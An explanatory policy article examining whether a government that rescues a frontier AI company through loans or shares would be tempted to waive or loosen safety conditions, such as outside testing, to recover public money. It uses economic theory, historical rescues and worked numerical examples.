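# Safety conditions and repayment in government rescues of AI companies

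## How a government rescue can set repayment against safety

In a government rescue, or bailout, a government uses public money to keep a company from failing. It can lend the company money, guarantee its debts, or buy its shares. Governments usually justify a rescue by citing the damage a collapse would do to others, such as mass layoffs or a run on the banks. They want the money back, and they often want the company to change how it behaves. The United States asked for both when it rescued banks, the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

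Since late 2025 politicians, investors and AI companies have argued over whether a government might rescue a frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A government that did so could attach safety conditions to the money, such as outside testing before each release, to reduce harm from the company's AI. If it also took shares, they would gain value when the company sold more and released sooner, but the safety conditions can slow releases and raise costs. Officials who want the public's money back would then have a reason to be lenient about the conditions. Whether they would act on it is disputed, and no case settles the question directly, because as of early December 2026 no government had rescued a frontier developer.

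### From rescue to exit

A rescue starts when a company cannot pay its bills or renew its debts, and private lenders will not help on terms it can afford. The government steps in and receives a claim on the company in exchange. If it lends, the company owes it a fixed sum plus interest. If it buys shares, it holds a stake worth a percentage of the company's eventual value. It may also take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set now. These pay off only if the market price rises above the set price. Some governments hold a golden share, which gives them a veto over certain company decisions but little claim on profits, so they have little financial reason to care about the share price.

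The government and the company normally sign the conditions when the money goes in. The company has almost no bargaining power then, since the alternative is bankruptcy, so the government can ask for a great deal. The company gains bargaining power later, as it cuts costs, wins customers and finds private investors again. The government, meanwhile, begins to consider its exit, the sale or repayment that ends its holding. Any conditions that apply only during the holding expire at that exit.

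After the 2008 rescues, the US government sold its stakes fairly quickly. It ended up with about 92% of AIG and 60% of General Motors, and had sold the last of both by around 2013. Its aim was to stabilize the companies and leave. Patterson and Mallaby recalled this in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They contrasted it with the stakes the government has taken since 2025, a portfolio of 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion with no common purpose or planned end.

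### The break-even price

A lender needs a company to stay solvent long enough to repay a fixed sum and gains nothing if the company's value doubles, whereas a shareholder's return rises and falls with market value. For a government that holds a stake, the most politically important figure is the break-even price, the share price at which selling the stake would return all the public money put in.

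break-even price = public money not yet recovered ÷ number of shares still held

Suppose a government pays $20 billion for 500 million shares in a failing AI company, so its break-even price is $40. Three years later, the shares trade at $42. The stake is worth $21 billion, and the finance minister can announce a profit of $1 billion. Then outside testers find that the company's next model gives real help with cyberattacks, and a safety condition requires the company to delay the model for six months. The shares fall 10% to $37.80, which reduces the stake to $18.9 billion, and a sale would lose the public $1.1 billion. If the government had lent the $20 billion instead, the company would still owe the same amount, and the delay would matter to the lender only if it threatened the company's survival.

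Selling in stages moves the target. If the government sells 200 million of its shares at $35, it takes in $7 billion and has $13 billion left to recover from 300 million shares. The break-even price on those is about $43.33. An early sale at a loss therefore makes the rest of the stake harder to sell without one. (The sums here leave out what the government pays in interest on the money it borrowed for the rescue, which would push the price higher still.)

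The contrast between loans and shares weakens when a borrower is close to default. Six months of lost sales may then decide whether the lender gets paid at all, and the lender starts to think like a shareholder. The same goes for a guarantee, which costs the government nothing until the company fails to pay.

A stake puts less pressure on a government when the shares are worth far more than it paid for them. In August 2025 the US government turned grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking, into 9.9% of Intel at $20.47 a share, in effect its break-even price, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. By mid-2026 Intel's shares had risen almost 400%, on Mallaby's estimate. A government with that gain could absorb a costly condition and still report a large profit, whereas one whose shares were a dollar or two below break-even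 could not. The Intel stake has still changed official behavior in one respect. Patterson and Mallaby cited press reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned other technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel for their chips. He was promoting sales for a company the government partly owned, which does not go as far as relaxing a safety rule for it.

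### What safety conditions would cost

Five kinds of condition come up most often for AI companies, and they burden a company in different ways.

| Condition | What the company must do | What it mainly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Let outside evaluators check each new model for dangerous abilities before customers get it | Time, plus some staff and fees |
| Limits on release | Withhold a model, or some of its functions, from some or all customers until the risk is under control | Sales |
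| Spending on safety research | Devote a set share of its budget or computing power to making models safer | Money |
| Security of model weights | Guard the files of numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them can run the model | Money, and some time as staff work under tighter access rules |
| Incident reports | Tell the government about serious failures or misuse within a set period | Little directly; sales if the reports become public and alarm customers |

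Delays and lost sales are harder for shareholders to plan for than spending on research and security. A company can budget for that spending, and investors can allow for it when they first value the company. A limit on a model's release tends to come without warning, when the company has already paid to train the model and is about to earn from it. A fixed testing period is easy to plan around, but a bad result can turn it into an open-ended delay.

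US developers already face a mild version of the testing condition. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks them to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before public release (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). This review is voluntary, but a company that refused one required by a rescue would breach a contract it had signed in return for money.

### How a condition can weaken

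Suppose the rescue contract requires 60 days of outside testing before the company releases any major new model. The government could weaken this requirement most directly by formally waiving the test for a particular model. The two sides could also amend the contract to require only 20 days, perhaps in exchange for faster repayment. Officials could instead keep the wording but interpret it leniently, agreeing with the company that its new model is only an update of the old one and so not "major". Finally, the government could fail to enforce the requirement, doing nothing even though everyone involved knows the company released a model after only 30 days of testing.

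Some ways of weakening a safety condition are much easier to detect than others. A waiver or an amended contract is a document that a legislature can demand and a journalist can find. A lenient interpretation may survive only in emails between the company and the department that manages the shares, and non-enforcement may leave no record unless an outsider learns of the breach. Counting a rescue's waivers would therefore probably miss much of the weakening. An official concerned about the share price would also find the less visible methods most convenient.

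Much therefore depends on oversight. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion rescue fund that Congress created in October 2008, had regular audits, a congressional oversight panel and a special inspector general who reported every quarter. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what recipients did with the money. Fortune (2026) found in July that the corporate stakes the federal government has acquired since 2025 have no such oversight.

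### Bailout talk, 2025 to 2026

The current argument dates from November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in a public interview that the federal government provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data center chips. Within a day she withdrew the remark, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Critics remained concerned, and in January 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask when the company would seek a bailout. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), published by her office, compared the company's reported loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 with its commitments to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. It also listed earlier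 requests to the White House, including one in March 2025 for tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure.

By the summer, discussion had shifted from guarantees to government ownership. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and place it in a public fund with voting rights and board seats. Three days later, President Trump said the government might also take stakes, though he had in mind voluntary and much smaller ones. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. "It would be a beautiful thing." Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concluded that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow.

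In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of its March funding round. According to Reuters, Altman's idea was for every leading US developer to give the same share to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were early and conceptual, and a deal might need an act of Congress. Other companies showed little interest. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had already been unenthusiastic about government stakes in June, according to Semafor. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes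 in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, reported that the White House had published no details as of July.

In the OpenAI talks, Altman reportedly brought up a government stake in the company with Lutnick, who had reportedly warned him shortly before against releasing a new model, GPT-5.6, without the government's approval. This bears directly on safety conditions because the same official was discussing government ownership of part of the company and judging when it could sell its product.

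The stake OpenAI described would be a gift, though, unlike a stake bought in a rescue. The government would have paid nothing for it, so any sale would be a gain. Ministers would have no loss to explain to taxpayers and no deadline for recovering the money. But a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would still take about $4.3 billion off the public's holding, just as it would if the government had bought the stake. Such a fall might seriously affect a fund that meant to pay yearly dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. Without them, a fund would have to sell shares to have anything to distribute.

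A gift could also lead to a rescue later. Mallaby, who thinks OpenAI's finances are weak, read the offer as a signal to investors that the government would steer contracts to the company to keep it afloat. Patterson was more inclined to think the company had plenty of access to capital.

Falling share prices made the question more pressing in the autumn. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year by November 20. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had the steepest reported fall after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Trump publicly urged the board to take him back, and it did so on November 23. The shares then opened 33% higher at $165.57, still far below October's record of $239.24 (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates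 Jensen Huang as CEO*).

This episode was not a government bailout in the sense used here, because no public money went in and the government received no shares in return, although Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reported the view that it was the first bailout of the AI industry. But it shows officials vouching for a company on a security question while the president was pressing for its recovery. Nvidia said it had relied on input "from senior levels of the United States government" in deciding that Huang posed no national security risk. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) contrasted that statement with the federal investigations still under way.

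Some critics use "bailout" more broadly. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which provide cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which support a business through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. They classify as covert a large permitting bill that the Senate had passed and the House had yet to vote on, though they grant that it contains no explicit language making taxpayers pay for a rescue. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, wants Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry in advance. A covert bailout gives the government no shares to sell and usually comes with no safety conditions.

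## The case that the government will relax its safety conditions

People who expect a government to relax its safety conditions after a rescue point to a conflict of interest, because the government would decide whether to delay a product and would lose money if it did. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quoted Senator Angus King of Maine asking whether officials would pass a regulation that cut the profits of a company they partly owned. King called this a "built-in conflict of interest". Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, similarly objected in WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. King and Purser were discussing stakes in companies that were not failing. The conflict would be stronger after a rescue, because the government would also have public money to recover.

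### Warren and the critics of the OpenAI stake

Senator Elizabeth Warren is concerned, according to Quartz, that a government with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a powerful incentive to rescue the company in a crisis and to go easy on safety regulation until then. In her own letters, Warren makes these two complaints separately. In November 2025 she wrote to two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have "no choice but to step in with public funds" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She turned to safety in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee's chairman on June 8, 2026, criticizing the June 2 executive order for leaving model reviews voluntary and accusing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent of handing the industry "a free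 pass" that put Americans at risk (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Warren blamed donations for that leniency, not a government stake, and the government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she told a hearing three days later that Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and that its chief executive had donated to the White House ballroom, and she linked these gifts to looser controls on chip exports to China. If donations and lobbying already soften the rules, a stake would add to that pressure, and it would be hard to tell afterward whether the stake or the donations and lobbying had caused a waiver.

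Warren's nearest example of a government giving up conditions as it takes shares is Intel. The company's 2024 grant of nearly $8 billion required it to invest over $100 billion in US factories and to meet milestones before each payment. Intel also agreed generally not to buy back its own shares for five years, to work closely with unions, and to share excess profits with the government. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren quoted Intel's filing on the deal that replaced the grant with equity. The filing stated that Intel's obligations under the CHIPS Act "will be considered discharged" as far as the law allowed. Some limits survived, including one on spending CHIPS money on buybacks. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on all but a few matters. The dropped conditions concerned factories and jobs, and officials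 gave them up as they took the shares, before they had a share price to protect. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials will trade conditions away, but it only weakly supports the claim that owning shares makes them do it.

Warren is open to government stakes in companies. She and Senator Bernie Sanders co-sponsored an amendment that would have required companies to give the government warrants, equity or senior debt in return for CHIPS Act money. She also told Lutnick that government stakes, if managed openly, can keep companies focused on long-term investment.

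Free-market critics also object to OpenAI's offer of shares to the government. The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* called it "a recipe for cronyism and regulatory capture" and predicted that companies with government shareholders might look for bailouts if an AI bubble burst. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* said that close ties to the government just before OpenAI's initial public offering would also protect the company politically against regulation. Morin (2026) observed in a newsletter that ethics rules in other industries exist to stop a supervised company from making large gifts to its supervisor. On this reading, OpenAI is offering the shares to create a conflict of interest.

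Governments have owned shares in companies they regulate, including banks and carmakers. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, scenarica argues that AI is different because a bank's regulator and its shareholders both want it to stay solvent, whereas an AI regulator must sometimes hold back a product that would sell. The essay calls this "the deliberate destruction of near-term value". This overstates the difference, since capital rules lower a bank's returns and a recall can cost a carmaker a lot of money. But there is still a difference of degree, because capital rules protect a bank's shareholders from its failure, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who own no part of the developer.

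### From a stake to a waiver

When the government owns a stake in an AI company, each delay becomes a public loss that anyone can calculate. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its model Fable 5, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The government owned no Anthropic shares, so the direct cost fell on the company, its customers and its investors. If Anthropic had been publicly traded and the Treasury had held 40% of it, reporters could have multiplied the fall in the share price by the government's holding and published the taxpayers' loss that afternoon.

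Nobody can publish a matching figure for the harm that a safety condition prevents. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but no budget includes it, and an official who waives the condition has a 99% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. An official who enforces it must justify the delay without being able to point to the accident it prevented. If the damage does come, it may come years later, under another government or in another country.

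The company also knows far more than the government about how a condition would affect its business. Its staff are best placed to judge whether sixty days of testing will set a launch back by six months or lose a large customer to a rival. They have reason to overstate the harm to the business and understate the danger, and a finance ministry official has few ways to check. Key people can also threaten to leave. Verret (2010), in *Bailout Through a Public Choice Lens*, recalls that AIG's chief executive, Robert Benmosche, signaled that he would resign over the government's limits on pay. Senior AI researchers, whom rivals would hire at once, could make the same threat over a safety condition.

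The officials who manage the stake want to announce that the public has its money back. US law has pushed officials in that direction before. When Congress created TARP in 2008, one of the purposes it listed in the act was to use the money in a way that "maximizes overall returns to the taxpayers". Others were to protect savings and home values and to promote jobs and growth. Spiteri (2017), in *The Government as an Unexpected Shareholder*, notes that Congress left it unclear how officials should rank these aims when they clashed. The return on the shares is the easiest of them to measure, and a minister who sells at a profit gets the credit immediately.

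### Who could object to a waiver

A rescue contract has two parties, the government and the company. If both want to drop a safety condition, someone else has to object, and legal scholars who studied the 2008 rescues found few people in a position to do so. Verret (2009), in *Treasury Inc*, concluded that sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent, shielded the Treasury from federal securities law and state corporate law when it used its power as a shareholder. The Treasury could therefore escape the legal duties that other controlling shareholders owe to smaller ones. Kahan and Rock (2011), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, judged that neither legal structures set up in advance nor later review by the courts held "much promise for controlling political interference". The remaining options were to invent new forms of accountability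 or to end government control quickly.

These scholars were mostly worried about the opposite danger, that politicians would sacrifice profit to other goals. Spiteri's example is Citigroup, in which the government held about 36% of the voting stock. The bank announced lower mortgage payments for borrowers who had recently lost their jobs, and it supported letting judges modify mortgages, which it had opposed before the government's involvement. To counter such pressure, Verret proposed a legal duty on the Treasury to maximize the value of its investment. In the rescue of an AI company, that duty would protect the other shareholders but make safety conditions harder to defend, because an official who enforced a costly condition might be breaking the law.

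Early American banking is a closer precedent for the fear that a government will relax safety conditions to protect its stake in an AI company. Pargendler's *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* draws on the United States, Brazil, China and Europe to argue that a state that both owns and regulates companies can distort its corporate law. In the early United States, a new bank needed a charter from the legislature. Spiteri explains that a government that owned shares in an existing bank had little reason to charter a competitor, and that the states had no incentive to open up the system until they gave up their financial interest in the banks in 1837. Those governments kept a rule strict to protect their shares. The same motive would favor leniency if the rule were a safety condition that lowered the value of the government's stake.

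### Time inconsistency

A government can have good reason to break its promise even if its officials are honest and patient. The policy that is best to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains the problem and uses a flood plain as one example. Ideally nobody builds there, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once houses are standing, protecting them is worth the cost. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect them.

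Their formal version has two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, and people choose actions, x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. A government that could bind itself in advance would take that into account when choosing π₂. One that waits until the second period finds x₁ already fixed, so it leaves this term out of its calculation:

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on social welfare, both directly and through x₂)

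If the term is zero, waiting does no harm. Otherwise the government gets a worse result than it could have, even though it made the best available choice at each date.

In a rescue, π₂ is the decision to enforce the safety condition, and x₁ is the company's early work on safety, such as hiring testers, building safeguards into the model and scheduling time for testing. The company does that work because it expects strict enforcement. By the time a model is ready for release, enforcement can no longer change how much of that work was done. It can prevent only the harm that this model would still cause, and it delays the release, so the government is more willing to grant a waiver than it would have wanted to be when it signed the agreement. A company that expects this prepares less. Its model then needs months of extra work to pass, so enforcement would cause a longer delay and a waiver becomes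 more likely.

Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that even a government that cares fully about the harm and owns no shares would weaken its safety conditions somewhat. Owning a stake makes the problem worse, because the government would then bear part of the company's losses if it kept its promise. The argument is weaker for conditions that do not depend on early preparation, such as a duty to report incidents. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to replace officials' discretion with rules that are slow to change. For economic policy, they suggested that Congress pass rules that would take effect only after two years.

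### The soft budget constraint

A rescue also changes what a company expects the next time it runs short of money. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, which rarely closed however much money they lost. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) he contrasted them with firms that must cover their own spending or close. A firm's budget constraint is soft when the firm can expect someone else, usually the state, to cover any shortfall through subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or favorable prices. Its managers then pay less attention to costs and customers, and more to the officials who can help them. One unexpected rescue need not have this effect, because the constraint softens when managers come to count on rescue and plan around it.

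*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a funder keeps paying for a bad project. Suppose a government has put $10 billion into a project that needs another $3 billion to finish and will then be worth $5 billion. The project is bad because it costs $13 billion in total. But the government can't recover the first $10 billion, so it does better to spend $3 billion and get $5 billion than to walk away. A company that can foresee this has less reason to avoid starting bad projects.

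A rescue contract might let the government withhold its next payment or call in its loans if the company broke a safety condition. Doing so could bankrupt the company and wipe out the government's own stake, so the company has reason to doubt the threat. Kornai's account therefore predicts that officials will keep the conditions in the contract but tolerate breaches and renegotiate repeatedly. However, a company that expects the state to cover its losses can also afford to spend generously on safety research. The soft budget constraint would then weaken limits on releasing models more than requirements to spend on safety.

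Warren makes a similar argument in less technical language. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), she said that AI companies were "quietly lining up for a handout" instead of cutting their borrowing or slowing their growth. The White House has promised not to provide one. Warren (2026) told Altman in her January letter that Sacks had declared "There will be no federal bailout of AI" but had not answered her letter asking for a commitment. Such a declaration is easy to make while the companies can still raise money. At the June hearing, Warren asked four witnesses whether they would support a bailout of AI companies. Two refused outright, and the other two, including a former member of Trump's National Security Council, hedged.

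### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a government puts $40 billion into a failing AI company and receives 40% of it. One safety condition requires lengthy outside testing before each major release. The testing reduces expected harm to the public by $5 billion, but it makes the company less valuable by the time the government sells its stake.

| | Condition kept | Condition waived |
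|---|---|---|
| Value of the company at exit | $93.5 billion | $110 billion |
| Value of the government's 40% | $37.4 billion | $44 billion |
| Result on the $40 billion | $2.6 billion loss | $4 billion gain |
| Extra expected harm to the public | None | $5 billion |

Waiving the condition is worth $6.6 billion to the government, and it turns a loss into a profit. What officials do depends on how much they care about the harm. Let their weight on harm be 1 if they count a dollar of harm to the public as heavily as a dollar in the Treasury, and 0 if they ignore it altogether. The government waives the condition if

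stake × lost value > weight on harm × expected harm

The lost value is $16.5 billion, the difference between the two exit values. The government's share of that is $6.6 billion, which exceeds the $5 billion harm, so even officials who count the harm in full will waive the condition. They would do so with any stake above 5 ÷ 16.5, or about 30%. With a 5% stake, the size that OpenAI discussed, a waiver would bring the government only $825 million, and officials would keep the condition unless they counted the harm at less than about a sixth of its value.

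The wish to break even can decide a close case. If the government had paid $25 billion for a 25% stake, a waiver would be worth about $4.1 billion to it. That is about $875 million less than the harm, so officials who gave the harm its full weight should keep the condition. But they would then have to report a loss of about $1.6 billion, while a waiver would let them report a profit of $2.5 billion. If announcing a profit is worth more than $875 million to them, they will waive the condition.

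If the condition really destroys $16.5 billion of value to avoid $5 billion of harm, society is better off with the waiver, and the government with the 5% stake is wrong to keep the condition. But suppose that nine tenths of the lost value goes to rivals, because customers buy from them instead. Society then loses only $1.65 billion and should keep the condition, provided the $5 billion is net of any harm the rivals cause with the extra business. The government with the 40% stake still waives the condition, because it would lose $6.6 billion on its shares by keeping it and has no stake in the rivals that would gain.

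Corporate tax gives a government an interest in the profits of private companies even when it owns no shares in them, as Spiteri points out. But taxes do not distort the choice in the same way, because the government also taxes the rivals and so loses little when customers move from one company to another. Equal stakes in every leading developer, which Altman has proposed, would have a similar effect. If the government held 40% of each, the condition would cost it only 40% of $1.65 billion, or $660 million, and it would keep the condition. However, a rescuer normally holds shares only in the companies that failed.

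### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if safety conditions are costly. In the example, a government that owns 40% of the company and gives full weight to the harm keeps the condition as long as it lowers the company's value by less than $12.5 billion, or about 11% of what the company would be worth without the condition. If testing and safeguards typically cost a developer a few percent of its value, even a large shareholder would gain little from waiving them, except when the share price was very close to break-even.

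The case also depends on the government acting on its interest in repayment. Citigroup's help for homeowners suggests that a government shareholder sometimes puts other goals first, and Congress gave the Treasury several goals in 2008. Officials may also prefer to sell quickly at a small loss rather than wait for a better price, and they would then care less about the value a waiver might add later.

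Finally, the argument requires that whoever can waive the condition also wants the money. In Washington in 2026, the two roles overlap. Semafor reported that Bessent wanted to use any shares in AI companies to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Bessent had reportedly played a leading role in drafting the order that made model reviews voluntary, and Lutnick runs the department that suspended access to Fable 5. On July 1 Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) suggested that the forum might let the government invest without regulating as heavily. The prospect of AI shares did not stop the Commerce Department from acting against Anthropic, but the department had no Anthropic shares at stake.

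## The case that the conditions will hold

A government that owns part of an AI company may enforce its safety conditions anyway. Enforcement may cost it little or nothing if safer products also sell better. It may have rescued the company for reasons that matter more to it than repayment. Or its officials may fear being blamed for an accident. Any one of these could be enough to keep a condition in force.

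### Safety that pays for itself

If customers prefer safer products and unsafe ones bring lawsuits, a safety condition can raise a company's share price. The government would then have no financial reason to waive it, however large its stake. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility for AI systems designed to obey the law. Designing them this way may carry an "alignment tax", meaning extra cost, lower performance or delay compared with building an otherwise similar unsafe system. But law-abiding systems may be especially valuable in fields such as health care and finance, and they could reduce lawsuits against their developers and users. If these benefits outweigh the drawbacks, the tax becomes an "alignment subsidy". The paper does not claim that this has happened, and it calls the effect on performance an open empirical question.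 It also concerns obedience to law, which overlaps only partly with conditions such as outside testing or limits on release.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that they also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and that some want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September,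 and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI says it has built protections for children, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August.

No court has yet valued these claims, but Meta's $18 billion settlement in August over teenagers' addiction to social media suggests their scale. That is about 2% of OpenAI's March valuation. Suppose that $1 billion of extra safeguards would cut a company's chance of such a settlement from 30% to 10%. The safeguards would save the company an average of $3.6 billion in settlement costs, so a government with a 40% stake would want the company to pay for them. A federal waiver would not stop the states from suing, since state attorneys general enforce their own laws and hold no shares in the company.

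The evidence on customers is weaker. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked businesses why they had moved to a new language model. They cited security and safety most often (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%), according to figures quoted by Willison (2024). "Security and safety" may mostly mean protecting the customer's own data, which does little for anyone else. Dataiku's *Best LLMs for business* reports a later poll of 600 chief information officers, in which 55% had switched supplier at least once, mainly to cut costs. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* attributes much of Anthropic's growth among large companies to heavy use for coding, and adds that its models' progress in writing and reasoning impressed technology chiefs. Some of them also said they trusted reasoning models more because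 they were more accurate. Dataiku sells AI software and a16z is a venture capital firm, so both, like Menlo, have a commercial interest in the subject. Together the surveys suggest that businesses will pay for a reliable model, but they don't show that businesses will pay for a model that is safer for other people.

Insurance could make up some of the difference if insurers charged careless developers more. But according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors in its October share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Insurers cannot usefully price a loss they cannot cover. Shareholders' losses are limited too. If a company worth $110 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most $110 billion, and other people bear the rest. Chakravorti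 (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about risks to the public and calls for a second document covering them. Investors who read only the prospectus have little reason to value a safeguard whose benefits go to outsiders.

### Conditions that a company would not choose

The main objection is that a company already has reason to do any safety work that raises its value. If four weeks of testing maximizes that value, the company will test for four weeks without a contract. A condition changes what the company does only if it requires more testing than that, and the extra testing lowers the company's value.

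Companies' behavior suggests that some safety measures put them at a disadvantage. After its settlement, Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar protections, and OpenAI has responded to the states by asking for industry-wide policies. Neither would have much reason to do so if the measures won customers from rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too.

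A month later Anthropic did slow down a little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has unusual freedom to make such choices. It is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out a plan to give a company run by the founders 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, while a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Owners like these can choose safety that costs them money. If a government replaced them with managers hired to restore the share price, it might have to use contracts to enforce safety measures that the company had previously taken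 voluntarily.

A company short of cash is another exception. It may skip testing that would pay for itself in two years because it needs revenue this month. A safety condition would then constrain the managers and still make the company more valuable by the time the government sells its stake.

Even a condition that does lower a company's value may lower it only slightly. At the length of testing that maximizes the company's value, one more day costs almost nothing, because the gains and losses from extra testing are in balance there. The cost grows faster the further the condition goes beyond that point. As an invented example, suppose that the loss follows this rule:

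lost value = $50 million × (extra weeks of testing)²

Suppose also that each extra week prevents $250 million of expected harm to the public, and that the government owns 40% of the company.

| Extra weeks | Value the company loses | Government's share of the loss | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | $80 million | $500 million |
| 4 | $800 million | $320 million | $1 billion |
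| 8 | $3.2 billion | $1.28 billion | $2 billion |
| 16 | $12.8 billion | $5.12 billion | $4 billion |

Officials who count the harm in full, and compare it with the government's share of the loss, will keep the condition if it adds no more than 12.5 weeks. If they count the harm at a quarter of its value, that limit falls to about three weeks. The prospect of repayment therefore threatens strict conditions much more than modest ones. But if the launch date is fixed and even a short delay would lose a major customer, the loss is large from the start, and modest conditions are at risk too.

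Share prices could help settle how often safety measures are profitable. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Once they trade, investors' reaction to an unexpected delay for safety reasons will show whether they expect the delay to cost the company money, provided that the announcement does not also reveal a problem with the model. The idea that safety is profitable would also gain support if insurers charged lower premiums to developers that accept outside testing, or if customers paid more for tested models. It would lose support if a rescued company lobbied to end its testing condition as soon as it was profitable again.

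### Rescues with other aims

Governments usually rescue companies to save jobs, protect suppliers or keep an industry in the country, and rarely as an investment. If a rescue achieves those aims, they may accept a loss on the shares. Goolsbee and Krueger, who describe the rescue of two carmakers in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (2015), are economists who took part in the Obama administration's decision. They had expected that if both companies collapsed, at least 500,000 to 1 million jobs would be lost immediately. The government went ahead even though about $20 billion of earlier loans was unlikely to be repaid, and polls presented at meetings with the president suggested that large majorities opposed bailouts. It did not recover all its money, but Goolsbee and Krueger judge the rescue a success because it helped the wider economy.

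If the companies had failed, the government would have paid more for unemployment benefits and health care, and a federal insurer would have taken on tens of billions of dollars in pension liabilities. The break-even price leaves out these avoided costs. In the earlier example of a $40 billion rescue, keeping the safety condition meant a loss of $2.6 billion. If the company's collapse would have cost the government $5 billion, the rescue still left the government $2.4 billion better off. Officials who can explain this to voters have less need to waive the condition to make a profit.

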